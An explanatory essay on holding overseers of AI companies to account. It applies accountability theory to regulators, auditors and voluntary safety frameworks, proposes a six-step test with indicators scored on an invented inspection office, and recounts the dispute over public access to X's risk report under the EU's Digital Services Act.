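# Holding AI Overseers to Account: Regulators, Third-Party Audits and Voluntary Commitments

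## What it means for an overseer of AI to be accountable

An overseer of artificial intelligence (AI) is anyone who checks the companies that develop it. Regulators enforce laws, and third-party auditors examine a company's systems or practices against a stated standard. Companies also make voluntary commitments, which are public promises not required by law, and often act as their own overseers by judging whether they have kept them.

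Overseers can fail, and the failure is often hard to see. A regulator may leave a complaint unread, an auditor may approve a model after barely testing it, or a company may reword a promise shortly before breaking it. Outsiders can't easily tell whether an overseer that reports no problems looked carefully or never looked, so overseers also need to answer to somebody.

### Who the overseers answer to

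Regulators usually sit in a long chain of delegation. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) describes this chain in a parliamentary democracy. Voters hand power to representatives, representatives to ministers, and ministers to civil servants and agencies. Each recipient then owes an account to whoever gave it power. Everyone in the middle is both an actor, who has to give an account, and a forum, which receives one.

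In the European Union, the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, such as the models behind chatbots. The Commission answers to the elected European Parliament, which can force it to resign by a two-thirds vote. In the United States, state attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the states, do some of this work. California's attorney general, for example, enforces the state's 2025 law on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Attorneys general have to persuade a court to impose a penalty, and in most states they are elected.

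Both chains of accountability end with the voters, but few people choose a candidate because of how an office handled an AI company. Inaction is also harder to challenge than action. A company can challenge a Commission fine in the EU's Court of Justice, but a member of the public who thinks the AI Office closed a case too early has no equally simple way to challenge that decision.

The chain of accountability is shorter for private auditors, such as consultancies and specialist testing groups, and may lead back to the developer being audited. Often the developer chooses the auditor, pays it and decides what it may see. Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi note in *Accountability in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that the party that delegates a task can be different from the party that is owed an account of it. They should be different in an AI audit, because the developer commissions the work but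 regulators, customers and the public rely on the result. But if the auditor's duties come only from its contract, it is accountable only to the company it is examining.

*Who Can Say No?* (2026) warns that "whoever pays the checker owns the checker", citing Enron's auditor, which took millions from the energy company, signed its books and collapsed along with it. This is too strong as a general rule. Listed companies still pay their auditors, but since 2002 a public board in the United States has inspected those auditors' work and can discipline them, so they also answer to someone other than the client. Payment for the audit is also only one source of trouble. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) says auditors who also work as consultants have a serious conflict of interest.

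Voluntary commitments have the shortest chain of accountability. The main example is the safety framework, in which a developer sets out how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish one. In the simplest case, the company writes the framework, tests its own model against it and decides whether the results are good enough for release. Its board may ask questions, but the board is part of the company that made the promise, so there may be no forum to hold the company to account. Novelli and colleagues write that "to be accountable only to oneself means not being accountable at all." This changes once an outsider has a role. California's law required the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, which gave the attorney general a say over documents that had begun as voluntary.

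### Bovens's definition

Critics of the EU had long complained of "accountability deficits", and Bovens wanted a way to establish whether such deficits existed. For that the word needed a narrow meaning. He defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. He breaks this down into seven elements. Suppose that a parliamentary committee wants to know why a regulator closed an inquiry into an AI developer without taking action:

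1. There is a relationship between an actor (the regulator) and a forum (the committee).
2. The actor has an obligation to come forward. If the head of the regulator is free to decline the invitation, this element is missing.
3. The actor has to explain and justify. A notice that the file is closed does not count, but reasons for closing it do.
4. The account concerns the actor's own conduct, which here means how the regulator ran the inquiry.
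5. The forum can pose questions.
6. The forum can pass judgement, for example by concluding that the regulator gave up too soon.
7. The actor may face consequences.

An overseer can easily report on developers' conduct instead of its own. A regulator's annual report, for example, may describe at length what developers did and hardly mention what the regulator did about it.

In practice, the seven elements come down to three conditions: someone outside the overseer can get the information, the overseer must justify itself before a forum that can question it, and a bad answer can have consequences. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, finds much the same parts in clause 61 of Magna Carta, the charter that English barons forced their king to accept in 1215. Any four of twenty-five elected barons could take a grievance to the king or his chief justice and claim redress, and the barons could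 resort to force if they got none. Kun adds that work on accountable AI tends to focus on requests for information and the replies, and often leaves out the debate between the two sides. This gap also matters for overseers, because a regulator that answers a written question with a prepared paragraph supplies information without having its reasons tested.

Most writing on accountability in AI concerns the people who design, build and use the systems. Novelli and colleagues build on Bovens to set out three conditions for demanding answers from them. The agent (whoever must answer) and the forum (whoever they answer to) must both recognise the forum's authority, because otherwise reporting is voluntary. The agent must be open to questioning from outside, and the arrangement must limit the agent's freedom to use its delegated power as it likes. Novelli and colleagues then list seven features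 to specify: the context, the range of tasks, the agent, the forum, the standards, the process and the implications. In their example, a customer of a bank that uses AI to decide on loans can ask it to explain a credit assessment based on discriminatory data, and may get the decision revised.

These questions apply equally well when a regulator or auditor takes the bank's place. They add to Bovens's seven elements the standard against which the forum judges. The political scientist Staffan Lindberg (2009) argues in *Accountability* that there can be no accountability without standards or measurable expectations, since nobody could tell acceptable conduct from unacceptable. This is a problem for AI oversight because a forum may know what a developer should have done and still have little idea what a competent inspection of that developer would have involved.

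Novelli and colleagues also distinguish four goals of accountability: compliance with standards, reporting, oversight and enforcement. Writing before the AI Act took its final form, they saw agreement in the EU forming around compliance with general values, while the rules on oversight and enforcement were still quite undefined. They warn that opaque AI systems reproduce the "many hands" problem, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that nobody can identify who was responsible. Oversight adds more people, as when a regulator relies on an auditor who relied on the developer's test results. Bovens describes the reverse problem of "many eyes", in which an actor must answer to several forums, each with its own criteria, and may satisfy one while failing another.

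### Transparency, consultation and good conduct

Bovens regards transparency as a prerequisite for accountability, although people often use the two words as synonyms. Open records can give a forum the information it needs, but publishing them does not ensure that any particular body will scrutinise them. An auditor who posts a full report online has met the first of the three conditions and possibly neither of the others. If no one is entitled to ask why the auditor skipped a test, readers have to guess the reason.

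Publication can still change behaviour. Bovens cites school inspectors in the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, who put their reports on individual schools online. He found little evidence that many parents acted on the reports, yet local head teachers increasingly felt obliged to account for themselves in public. The same could happen to an AI company whose rivals publish more than it does. But this pressure depends on the company's own sense of obligation. Bovens leaves open, as an empirical question, whether public reporting and citizen panels amount to full accountability, since the possibility of judgement and sanction is often lacking.

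Consultation differs from accountability in its timing. When the AI Office asks companies and civil society groups for views on draft guidance, it is collecting advice about what to do next, whereas accountability concerns what the office has already done. Bovens criticises the Commission for blurring the two when it offered wider participation as a way to become more accountable. He concedes that they can be hard to separate in practice, because a minister who expects hard questions afterwards will often adjust the policy beforehand. Novelli and colleagues use a broader definition, counting some checks made before anything has gone wrong as "proactive" accountability. The narrower usage is safer for an overseer, because a regulator can consult everyone about its plans and still not explain why it failed to carry them out.

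Being accountable is different from behaving well. *Two Concepts of Accountability* (Bovens, 2010) separates accountability as a virtue, a quality that people praise in officials or organisations, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which a forum can hold them to account. The virtue is popular but vague. Bovens reports a survey of bills before the US Congress between 2001 and 2006 that found the word "accountability" in 50 to 70 titles per two-year term, though most of the bills hardly used it again, let alone defined it. An auditor may answer to nobody even if it is careful and honest, while a careless auditor may be answering to a licensing agency that is about to withdraw its licence. Anyone judging an arrangement has to ask about the mechanism, because the virtue may be lost when the staff who had it leave.

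An overseer can be controlled without being held accountable. Bovens points out that orders and financial incentives can steer an organisation's conduct without any procedure that requires it to explain itself. A developer that drops an auditor after a critical report exercises this kind of control, because the auditor suffers a consequence without having to account for its work.

### Do there have to be sanctions?

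Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include the possibility of sanctions. Bovens thinks it should, because that possibility separates being held to account from volunteering information. The possibility is enough, so a forum that never punishes anyone can still qualify. He prefers "consequences" to "sanctions", partly because forums also approve and reward, and partly because "sanction" suggests formal penalties. Ombudsmen, who investigate complaints against public bodies, often cannot impose penalties but can still be very effective in getting redress.

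The consequences in Bovens's account range from fines and criminal penalties to a ruined reputation, and they need not come from the forum itself. An audit office may be unable to stop the waste it exposes, but parliament can then press the minister, who presses the agency. Similarly, a body with no power to fine anyone may still hold an AI regulator to account, but only if someone with power sometimes acts on its findings.

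On the opposing view, reporting, justification and debate are enough, and one argument for this is based on motives. *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation* (Mansbridge, 2009) contrasts the usual model, in which threats keep a representative in line, with one in which voters choose someone who already shares their aims. The representative then explains decisions and discusses them with voters, and the relationship doesn't rely on monitoring or sanctions. A safety-minded auditor could fit this model, but it is hard to know whether the aims match, particularly when the developer chose the auditor.

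Lindberg takes a position in between, requiring that the forum be able to punish a refusal to inform or explain, but not necessarily the decision itself. Ombudsmen, for example, typically cannot penalise an official for a poor decision, but they can go to court if the official withholds information or reasons. Without at least that power, Lindberg argues, decision-makers hold themselves to account "only as much as they like". Kun sounds stricter ("If there is no sanction, then there is no accountability") but accepts a sanction either for refusing to answer or for the conduct that comes to light.

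The dispute is partly about terminology. In *Mapping accountability*, Lindberg (2013) accuses Bovens and his Utrecht colleagues of wrongly taking "sanction" to mean only punishment and of renaming an old idea.

There is a little experimental evidence on whether justification works without punishment. *Accountability as a Warrant for Trust* describes a game in which two "senders" could entrust money to a "responder", who then decided how much to return. The experimenters varied whether the responder had to justify the decision and whether the senders could punish it. In the first round, a duty to justify seemed to make senders entrust more. After repeated play, participants' experience of earlier rounds became the main influence, and the significant effects disappeared. This slightly supports the idea that having to give reasons matters in itself, but strangers playing for small sums are in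 a very different situation from a regulator answering to a parliament.

For an overseer of AI, the first thing to secure is Lindberg's minimum, the possibility of a penalty for refusing to account for its work. If an auditor can withhold its working papers without penalty, debate about its work cannot begin, so the question of whether debate is enough does not arise. Bovens's test is more demanding because the overseer may also face consequences when it answers fully but the answer is bad.

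### What accountability is for

Bovens identifies three main purposes of accountability, each with its own test of an arrangement. The democratic purpose is popular control, and the test is whether elected bodies can find out what an agency does and get it to change course. The constitutional purpose is to prevent abuse of power, which requires a forum with enough investigative power to uncover wrongdoing and strong enough sanctions to deter it. The third purpose is learning, and the test is whether the arrangement gives officials feedback on their work and a reason to act on it.

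An arrangement may do well on one test and badly on another. Bovens suggests that this is true of the EU's independent agencies. The Court of Justice, the European Ombudsman and the EU's anti-fraud office increasingly watch over the agencies, which helps prevent abuse, but the agencies' link to elected bodies remains very indirect. Insulating an AI regulator from politicians would likewise give more protection against political favours but leave voters with less say over its priorities.

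The purposes can also work against each other. Bovens argues that people learn from an accountability process only if it is relatively "safe" for everyone involved, because otherwise they become defensive. Political accountability in particular tends to produce scapegoats and blame games. Suppose an auditor approves a model that later causes serious harm. A parliament will want to know who was at fault, while other auditors will want to know which test missed the problem. A televised hearing suits the parliament, but it gives the one person who could explain the missed test a strong reason to say as little as possible. A confidential review among auditors might bring out the explanation, but the public would be unable to judge whether anyone did their job.

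Adding more accountability does not always help. Philp (2009), in *Delimiting Democratic Accountability*, warns that some combinations of democracy and accountability can seriously damage politics, and that people who inflate the concept of accountability make harmful demands in its name. Bovens describes an "accountability trap", in which officials under frequent scrutiny get better at meeting the forum's requirements without necessarily getting better at their work. For example, an AI regulator judged by its number of inspections is likely to carry out more of them, whether or not they uncover any problems.

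## Testing an accountability arrangement step by step

The law or contract behind an overseer shows only what is supposed to happen. To check whether the three conditions hold in practice, someone has to go through the records of a fixed period, usually a year, and count what happened. The six-step test below requires the overseer's decisions, its correspondence with the forum, the forum's minutes and the legal text that connects the two. An outsider can carry it out, although gaps in the public record will leave some entries "unknown", which also count as results.

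The example throughout is an invented regulator, the Model Inspection Office, which inspects AI developers and answers to a committee of its national parliament.

### The six steps

1. Name the actor, the conduct and the standard. One sentence should hold all three, for example: "The Model Inspection Office must decide every serious complaint within 90 days and give reasons." The conduct has to be the overseer's own. The actor can be a whole organisation, and Bovens points out that a forum can then hold it to account for a collective result without worrying much about which official was responsible. If nobody has written a standard down, the tester records that as a gap, because the office will be able to dispute any standard the committee applies afterwards.

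2. Name the forum and the source of its authority. The source is usually a clause in a law, contract or charter, and the tester should copy it out. Courts and professional associations can also be forums, although they often delegated nothing to the people they judge. Bovens also counts informal obligations, such as press conferences, and self-imposed ones, such as voluntary audits. These belong in the record with a note that the overseer can probably stop whenever it likes. The invented office's founding law obliges its director to answer the committee's written questions and to appear before it once a year.

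3. List the information that the overseer owes the forum, and next to it what the forum received and when. If the law requires a document and it never arrived, the overseer has failed. If the committee needs a document but has no right to see it, the fault lies in the arrangement, and only a change in the law will reliably fix it. Anything the committee learned from a newspaper or a whistleblower goes on the list as well, since it shows what the official channel missed.

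4. Record the questions and how the overseer answered them. Each question gets its own line, with the date of the question, the date of the reply and a judgement on whether the reply addressed it. The tester should settle the rule for "answered" before reading any replies. A refusal that cites a legal ground, such as a developer's trade secrets, needs a separate category from silence. Follow-up questions matter too. In Kun's model of the process, a forum whose evaluation is incomplete goes back for more debate or more data, so a year without a single follow-up suggests that the committee accepted whatever it first heard.

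5. Record each adverse finding and what followed. An adverse finding is a conclusion by the forum that the overseer fell short. What followed may be a penalty, a corrected decision, a change in procedure, a reasoned rejection or nothing. The tester has to follow the finding beyond the committee's own minutes, since another body may act on it. Kun separates "updates" from sanctions because the aim of accountability is better conduct in future. A fine that leaves the faulty inspection method in place and a new method adopted without any fine should therefore have different entries.

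6. Separate powers on paper from powers used. For each power, the tester writes down its legal source, the date of its last use and any occasion on which the forum could have used it and did not. An unused power is not automatically a failure, but the threat of using it has to be believable. Forcing the whole European Commission to resign, for example, would be far too drastic a response to one badly handled file in the AI Office.

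Step 6 often takes the longest, because an unused power leaves few records. It is also the step that a hurried tester is most likely to skip. *LAAF*, a review of research on accountability for applications of large language models (the technology behind chatbots), notes that a governance committee can meet without any record that it has changed a decision (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026). An organisation chart would show such a committee as a working safeguard.

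### What to count

Each condition needs at least one indicator that two people could work out separately and get the same result. These six are a reasonable start:

| Condition | Indicator | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Share of decisions published | Decisions published with reasons, divided by all decisions, including decisions to take no action |
| Information | Share of required documents delivered on time | Documents that reached the forum by the deadline, divided by all those the law or contract requires |
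| Justification | Days to reply | The median and the longest wait, with unanswered questions counted as still open |
| Justification | Share of questions answered | Replies that address the question, divided by all questions asked |
| Consequences | Share of adverse findings that led to action | Findings followed by a penalty, correction or change in procedure, divided by all adverse findings |
| Consequences | Last use of each power | The date, or "never" |

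The counting rules matter because an office that ignored its hardest questions would look faster if only its replies were counted. Suppose the invented office replied to seven questions after 12, 15, 18, 20, 24, 30 and 41 days and never replied to three others, all of them open for more than 41 days. The median wait for the seven replies is 20 days. Including the three open questions raises it to 27, and the longest wait is still growing.

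Anyone can count 28 decisions on a website, but often only the office knows how many it made in total. If the office will not give that number, the tester should record "28 of an unknown number" and ask the forum to demand it.

These indicators are a proposal, since no standard set exists. Chaturvedi and colleagues reviewed 122 studies published between January 2022 and March 2026. Most of the studies that explicitly defined accountability followed Bovens in treating it as a relation between an actor and a forum, though this is a qualitative judgement, as the reviewers did not count how many studies used each definition. Researchers had not converged on how to measure accountability, and they paid least attention to enforcement and redress. The review lists eight public resources for testing such things as factual accuracy and bias. All eight measure what AI systems produce, and none measures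 whether human oversight is more than a formality or whether anyone responds to failures. Chaturvedi and colleagues suggest some indicators, including the share of incidents that an organisation closes and the share of planned audits it completes, but nobody has yet validated their framework.

Their review covers organisations that build and use AI, but research on public bodies has gone further in measuring accountability. *Accountability in public administration research* (2026) brings together several new measurement instruments, though it also finds many typologies of accountability that at first sight seem largely unrelated. A tester can borrow from this work but will still have to defend the choice of indicators.

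### The accountability cube

*The Accountability Cube* (Brandsma and Schillemans, 2013) presents one of the earlier instruments, designed to map how intense an accountability process is. Brandsma and Schillemans complained that scholars knew remarkably little about how accountability works in practice, because most of the literature either looked for the best definition or used game theory to show what happens when one side knows more than the other.

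The cube's three axes are information, discussion and consequences. A case's position in the cube depends on how much the actor tells the forum, how intensively the two discuss it, and how far the forum can reward, correct or punish the actor. Dividing each axis into low and high gives eight regions, from low on all three to high on all three. Two overseers with the same total across the three axes can fall in very different regions. A regulator that publishes every file but never faces a hearing would be high on information and near zero on discussion, while an auditor that a licensing body questions closely in private could be the reverse.

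The three stages need not come in order. Fraussen, Albareda and colleagues (2021), in *A matter of information, discussion and consequences?*, describe the process in the cube as continuous and repeating, so a hearing can prompt a request for more documents, which leads to another hearing. They also note that some earlier researchers measured discussion by the norms forums use to judge, and others by how often forums made site visits or held inquiries. A tester who counts hearings therefore measures only part of the discussion.

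Brandsma and Schillemans applied the cube to Dutch and Danish civil servants on the committees of national experts that help settle how EU policies take effect. Each official was the actor, and a superior in the home ministry was the forum. The superiors could mostly reward or punish their staff, so these ministries would have scored well on a test of those powers alone. But the superiors did not actively look for information and did not often discuss what had happened in the committee. They relied largely on what the officials chose to send, and read it selectively because they were busy. When an official sent no written report of a meeting, a later discussion of it became less likely.

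The same thing could happen to a parliamentary committee that has strong powers over an AI regulator but waits for the regulator's annual report and bases its questions on it. The regulator would then, in effect, decide which parts of its work the committee examined.

Later uses of the three dimensions show that much depends on how a researcher measures them. Fraussen and colleagues surveyed interest groups active in the EU about how leaders account to their members. Business groups did more on discussion and consequences, while citizen groups concentrated on information. The information measure included communication with the public, which the researchers acknowledge can also serve to recruit members or attract media attention. A count of an AI company's safety announcements would have the same weakness. Their measure of consequences covered members' formal say over matters such as appointing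 the leadership, so it reflected the powers members held more than their use of them.

Tu (2024) divides consequences into rewards and punishments in *Unpacking the accountability cube and its relationship with blame avoidance*, which uses a survey of Chinese civil servants. A tester who records only penalties in step 5 would miss the committee's praise for reopening a badly handled case.

### Scoring the invented office

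In this invented example, the Model Inspection Office made 40 decisions in a year and published 28 of them with reasons, a share of 0.70. The parliamentary committee asked ten questions and got proper answers to seven, a share of 0.70. The committee made three adverse findings, one of which led to action, a share of 0.33.

The office's main problem is that nothing happened after two of the committee's three findings of fault. The average of the three shares, 0.58, obscures this because it suggests a middling performer with room to improve everywhere, when the problem is narrower and more serious. Pooling the counts makes the office look even better. It did what it should in 36 of 53 instances, or 0.68, because the 40 decisions far outnumber the three findings.

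An extreme case shows the problem with averages more clearly. Suppose a second invented office publishes every decision and answers every question but ignores every adverse finding. Its average score is 0.67, which is higher than the first office's, even though its lowest score is zero and criticism has no effect on it.

The lowest score is the fairer summary of whether an overseer is accountable, because all three conditions are necessary. There is also little reason to expect a strong score on one condition to raise the others. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on accountability, cites Brandsma and Schillemans for the point that a more detailed account need not lead to more discussion or more threatening sanctions.

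An average is useful mainly for following one overseer over time. If the Model Inspection Office published all 40 decisions next year and nothing else changed, its average would rise to 0.68, a real improvement that its lowest score, still 0.33, would not show. But in an average, more publication can make up for fewer consequences. That may be acceptable for two indicators of the same condition, such as published decisions and delivered documents, but it is hard to justify across conditions. Bovens criticises very broad definitions of accountability partly because their elements "cannot be measured along the same scale", and a milder version of the objection applies here. Publishing four more decisions adds 0.10 to one share, but nobody can say how much action on findings that is worth.

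Kun describes accountability as a chain of stages with a probability of moving from each to the next, but multiplying the shares here doesn't give the chance of getting through all three stages, because one share counts decisions, another questions and the third findings. Their product, 0.16, would be that chance if the shares described the same cases and each stage's share held for the cases that reached it. A tester with enough access can do better by following individual decisions from publication to questioning to correction.

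The office's lowest score, for consequences, is also based on the fewest cases, because it covers only three findings, of which the office acted on one. Acting on one more would have doubled the score to 0.67. If the three findings are treated as a sample of how the office usually responds to criticism, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 6 to 79 per cent (Wilson's method). The low score is therefore a reason to read the findings themselves. One of the two that the office ignored might concern a late annual report and the other a dangerous model that nobody inspected. The 12 unpublished decisions also need to be read individually. If all 12 closed an inquiry without action, the office has withheld the decisions that outsiders most needed to see.

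A fair report would therefore give all three shares with their counts, identify the lowest and describe the cases it is based on. It can also include the average for comparison with earlier years.

### Where the numbers mislead

A year without sanctions is the hardest result to interpret. The overseer may have done its job well, perhaps because it feared a penalty, or the forum may not have looked. The share of adverse findings that led to action doesn't help, because it can't be calculated when there are no findings. The tester has to check whether the forum chose any cases to examine for itself, whether it asked follow-up questions and whether anyone on its staff could understand a technical answer. *From Public Accountability to Accountee-Ability* (Steccolini, 2026) argues for the same shift of attention in public administration generally, from the governments that give accounts to the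 abilities of those who receive them. If the forum meets all three conditions and still found nothing wrong, the clean record is informative, but it shows only that the forum found no fault. Somebody would have to repeat some of the inspections to find out whether they were any good.

Counting also changes behaviour, which is how the accountability trap arises. In *Public eyes*, Meijer studied Dutch government websites on schools, hospital waiting lists and other public services. As with the online school inspection reports, citizens made little use of them, yet the organisations tried to score better on the indicators and comply with formal rules. That is much more encouraging if the indicators track the quality of the work.

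All the indicators in the table can be gamed. The Model Inspection Office could split ten of its published routine decisions in two, which would raise the share it publishes from 28 of 40 to 38 of 50, or 0.76, without releasing anything new. It could send quick holding replies and call them answers. It could lobby the committee to turn adverse findings into "observations", which need no response. The committee has its own reasons to agree, because if it makes only findings it knows the office will accept, it can report that the office acts on all of them.

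Fixing the counting rules before the year starts prevents some of this. Reading a random sample of the published decisions and replies also helps, because an office can't easily prepare for a sample it doesn't choose. A third precaution is to keep money and careers from depending on a single indicator. None of these protects completely. Chaturvedi and colleagues are right to call documentation the cheapest mechanism and "the easiest to mistake for accountability".

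Adding forums creates the "many eyes" problem. Three forums might ask for the same file in three formats, or two might want incompatible things, as when auditors criticise the office for slow inspections just after a court has annulled a decision for being rushed. Schillemans et al. (2021) found that chief executives of public agencies experience conflicting accountability demands as a major challenge. Conflict was associated with more controlling behaviour by the politicians above them, efforts by the agencies to build outside support, and more contact and information processing on both sides. Because this is an association, the extra control might be a cause of the conflict as well as a response to it. Either way, an overseer facing conflicting demands is likely to spend more time explaining itself.

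A single forum is not necessarily best. Willems and Van Dooren (2013), in *Wat is 'publieke verantwoording'?*, challenge the habit of treating public accountability as a problem in itself and stress that it has several forums and serves several functions. A court can check whether the invented office acted lawfully, which a committee of politicians would do badly. The committee can ask why the office spent the year on chatbots and ignored systems that help design proteins. The tester should therefore run the six steps separately for each forum and compare the lists. Two forums that ask for the same information for the same purpose are duplicating each other. If they judge the same conduct by different standards, they may both be needed, but somebody has to tell the overseer what to do when the standards conflict.

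The results should report separately how much staff time the arrangement takes. In 2011 the political scientist Matthew Flinders argued that too much accountability can itself be harmful, and *Loss of Balance* traces the decade of replies and empirical tests that his article prompted. Countries differ in how much they ask of their agencies. *Public sector accountability styles in Europe* (Schillemans, Overman and Flinders, 2022) compares the Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and finds that the British style imposes high process costs on agencies. For the invented office, the relevant figure is the share of working hours that staff spend on reports, hearings and replies. If 50 people work 80,000 hours a year and spend 12,000 of them on these tasks, that is 15 per cent, or the working time of between seven and eight people, which is then unavailable for inspecting models.

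Whether 15 per cent is too much depends on what the public gets for it. *Questions of Measurement* proposes a way to judge whether there is too little accountability or too much, based on five goals: transparency, control, restoration, punishment and reform. The same list can help identify requirements to drop. If nobody has questioned a quarterly report in three years and it serves none of the five goals, it could be dropped without much loss, and the three inspectors who write it could return to inspections.

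## Making an AI regulator's work visible

Most of the numbers in the six-step test have to come from the regulator. Fines and press releases are public, but outsiders can't see a complaint that an official read and set aside, or an inquiry that stalled for lack of staff, unless the regulator discloses it.

### What outsiders need to know

A forum first needs to know the regulator's priorities. No regulator can inspect every model, and a forum that doesn't know what the regulator planned to do can't tell whether it left a model uninspected by choice or through neglect. Staff numbers and the budget show whether the plan was realistic. If a regulator has four engineers and a duty to test thirty models a year, the fault for missed tests may lie with whoever set the budget.

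Counts of complaints, and of investigations opened and closed, help show how often a regulator acts. If a regulator received 200 complaints last year, opened 12 investigations and closed nine of them without action, but announces only the 12 investigations, the committee may overestimate how much it did. The committee will also want the regulator's reasons for not acting, which regulators have little cause to volunteer because such decisions are so hard to challenge.

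Officials have to talk to AI developers, who know more about their models than anyone else. A record of these meetings and letters lets outsiders compare what a company asked for with what it got. Privacy International's *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency* describes a case that the news organisation Investigate Europe uncovered. Microsoft and the lobby group DigitalEurope proposed near-identical amendments to make the environmental figures of individual data centres confidential, and the Commission adopted their text almost word for word. Another group of journalists has since challenged this secrecy under the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on environmental information, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres’ energy and water use*.

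The Commission has also resisted releasing records of such contacts. According to the International Ombudsman Institute's *Ombudsman regrets Commission approach to access to documents request*, it withheld four documents related to its meetings with Thorn, which sells tools for detecting child abuse images, while it was preparing a law on that subject. The European Ombudsman had recommended wider access so the public could see how such input had shaped the proposal.

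### What the laws require

The EU AI Act requires the European Commission to publish a list of the general-purpose models it classes as posing systemic risk. The Commission must also report to the European Parliament by August 2028 on whether the AI Office has enough powers and resources. The Act protects trade secrets, source code, security interests and the effectiveness of investigations. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August, sets out the detailed procedure for opening and closing a case against a developer, but it does not oblige the Commission to announce either step.

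Rules that apply to the whole Commission fill some of the gaps. The European Commission's (2024) rules on access to documents commit it to publishing management plans, annual activity reports, and minutes of the meetings that commissioners, their advisers and Commission managers hold with lobbyists. These documents cover the AI Office's priorities, resources and contacts only roughly, because the Office is one part of a large department and the duty does not cover meetings between developers and officials below manager level.

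The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) explains that the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois are built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The duty to disclose therefore falls mainly on developers. California's law, as signed in 2025, lets them redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or security if they describe and justify the cuts and keep the full text for five years. It also exempts incident reports, employees' reports and developers' assessments of the risks of using models internally from the state's public-records law. From 2027, however, the state's Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised annual summary of incidents, and the attorney general must produce one of employees' reports.

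New York's law sets up an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services that must report annually. In Illinois, people seeking information about the regulator's work start with the state's general public-records law, as they do in New York and California for anything those states' AI laws leave out. All three states let agencies withhold trade secrets and many investigation records. A Californian can read how a developer says it manages risk, but may therefore struggle to find out what the attorney general did with a complaint about the developer.

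### Four routes to the information

The best way to make a regulator's work visible is a public register that lists each case as it opens and closes, because anyone can see the totals without having to ask. The Commission keeps one for competition cases and an online overview of its enforcement against large platforms. News of the AI Office's early work has come out less systematically. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the Office's first formal requests to 24 August 2026. In October a Commission vice-president told a summit in Dublin about requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Speeches are a poor substitute for a register because the speaker chooses which cases to mention.

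Annual reports work well for budgets and trends, but they arrive late. EU law requires the European Commission to report each year on how it handled requests for documents. A tester can use that report to see how often the Commission refuses them, although the AI Office accounts for only a small part of the report.

Freedom-of-information requests let the applicant choose the subject. Under Regulation 1049/2001, EU citizens and residents can ask for any document the Commission holds and should get an answer within 15 working days, or 30 if the request is complex. If the Commission refuses, they can ask for a review, and then go to court or to the European Ombudsman. The Commission often misses these deadlines. In one case about a company's project application, it sent the Ombudsman its review decision almost four months late and withheld all 18 documents.

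Under the Commission's access rules, officials must refuse a request that would require them to create a new document. Asking for the AI Office's complaints log, if one exists, may therefore work better than asking how many complaints the office has rejected. Some records are also lost, because the Commission's systems delete unregistered emails after six months. *EO express 02/2026* (European Ombudsman, 2026) describes a finding of maladministration over a text message from the French president to the Commission's president. The Ombudsman asked the Commission to keep any document that someone has requested.

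The last route is confidential access for a chosen forum. Söderlund (2025), in *High-risk AI transparency?*, calls this "qualified transparency", an idea she traces to the legal scholar Frank Pasquale. A trusted expert body gets full access to a system and must keep what it learns secret. Söderlund argues that the AI Act already works this way, since it lets oversight bodies see what companies hide from everyone else. But the regulator's own work stays hidden. To examine it, a parliamentary committee, court or ombudsman needs similar access to the regulator's files.

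### The X risk report

A dispute over a social media company shows how the request route works when the regulator resists. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year, including the spread of illegal content. Platforms must send a report of the results to the Commission, which enforces the law. They must also publish the report within three months of receiving an independent audit, but may remove confidential passages. X, formerly Twitter, submitted its first report on 14 September 2023.

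Twelve days later Alexander Fanta, a journalist at the investigative outlet Follow the Money, asked the Commission for a copy. The Commission refused on 8 November, citing X's commercial interests, and he requested a review the next day. Fanta (2023), in *X's DSA risk assessment*, compared the report to a restaurant inspection, because users have an interest in knowing how a service protects them. When the Commission acknowledged the review request, it gave 30 November as the deadline for its answer. It refused again on 20 June 2024.

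By then the Commission had opened a formal investigation of X, which it gave as a further ground for refusal. It relied on a general presumption of non-disclosure, which allows an EU institution to refuse access to a whole category of documents without examining the one requested. EU courts have accepted such presumptions for files on mergers, state aid, infringements by member states and fraud. The Commission reasoned that a DSA investigation resembles a competition case because in both, only the parties may see the file, officials owe professional secrecy, and the documents are likely to contain business secrets. X's report was now in the investigation file, so the Commission did not assess it individually.

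Fanta complained to the Ombudsman in September 2024. The Ombudsman's staff inspected the withheld report, and in November her office told the Commission that the presumption looked unreasonable. X published a redacted version on 27 November, the last permitted day. Fanta objected that key parts were missing, so the inquiry continued.

On 3 November 2025 Teresa Anjinho, the current Ombudswoman, formally found maladministration. The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* explains that the comparison with competition law fails because the laws behind the accepted presumptions aim mainly to protect professional secrecy, whereas the DSA obliges platforms to publish their risk reports whether or not an investigation is open. Such a report therefore can't be entirely confidential. Anjinho asked the Commission to assess the document individually,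 including the passages X had removed, and to give specific reasons for anything it still withheld.

The European Commission declined to release a report early, arguing that this would bypass the DSA's timetable and could deprive a platform of its right to redact. It said that if the platform did not respond to a consultation, officials would have to judge for themselves which passages were sensitive, and the platform might sue. The Commission also considered the wish to scrutinise a platform's compliance a private interest, and argued that several private interests together do not amount to a public one.

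Anjinho closed the case on 7 May 2026 and upheld her finding. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give public access* (2026) points out that if a company's possible silence were reason enough to withhold a document, no institution could ever release one written by a third party. She also did not accept that the risks of a very large platform are a private matter, since they can include sexual violence and harm to children. She added that disclosure mattered even more because X had obstructed outside researchers. The Commission itself had fined X €120 million under the DSA, and Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* lists restrictions on researchers' access to public data among the violations.

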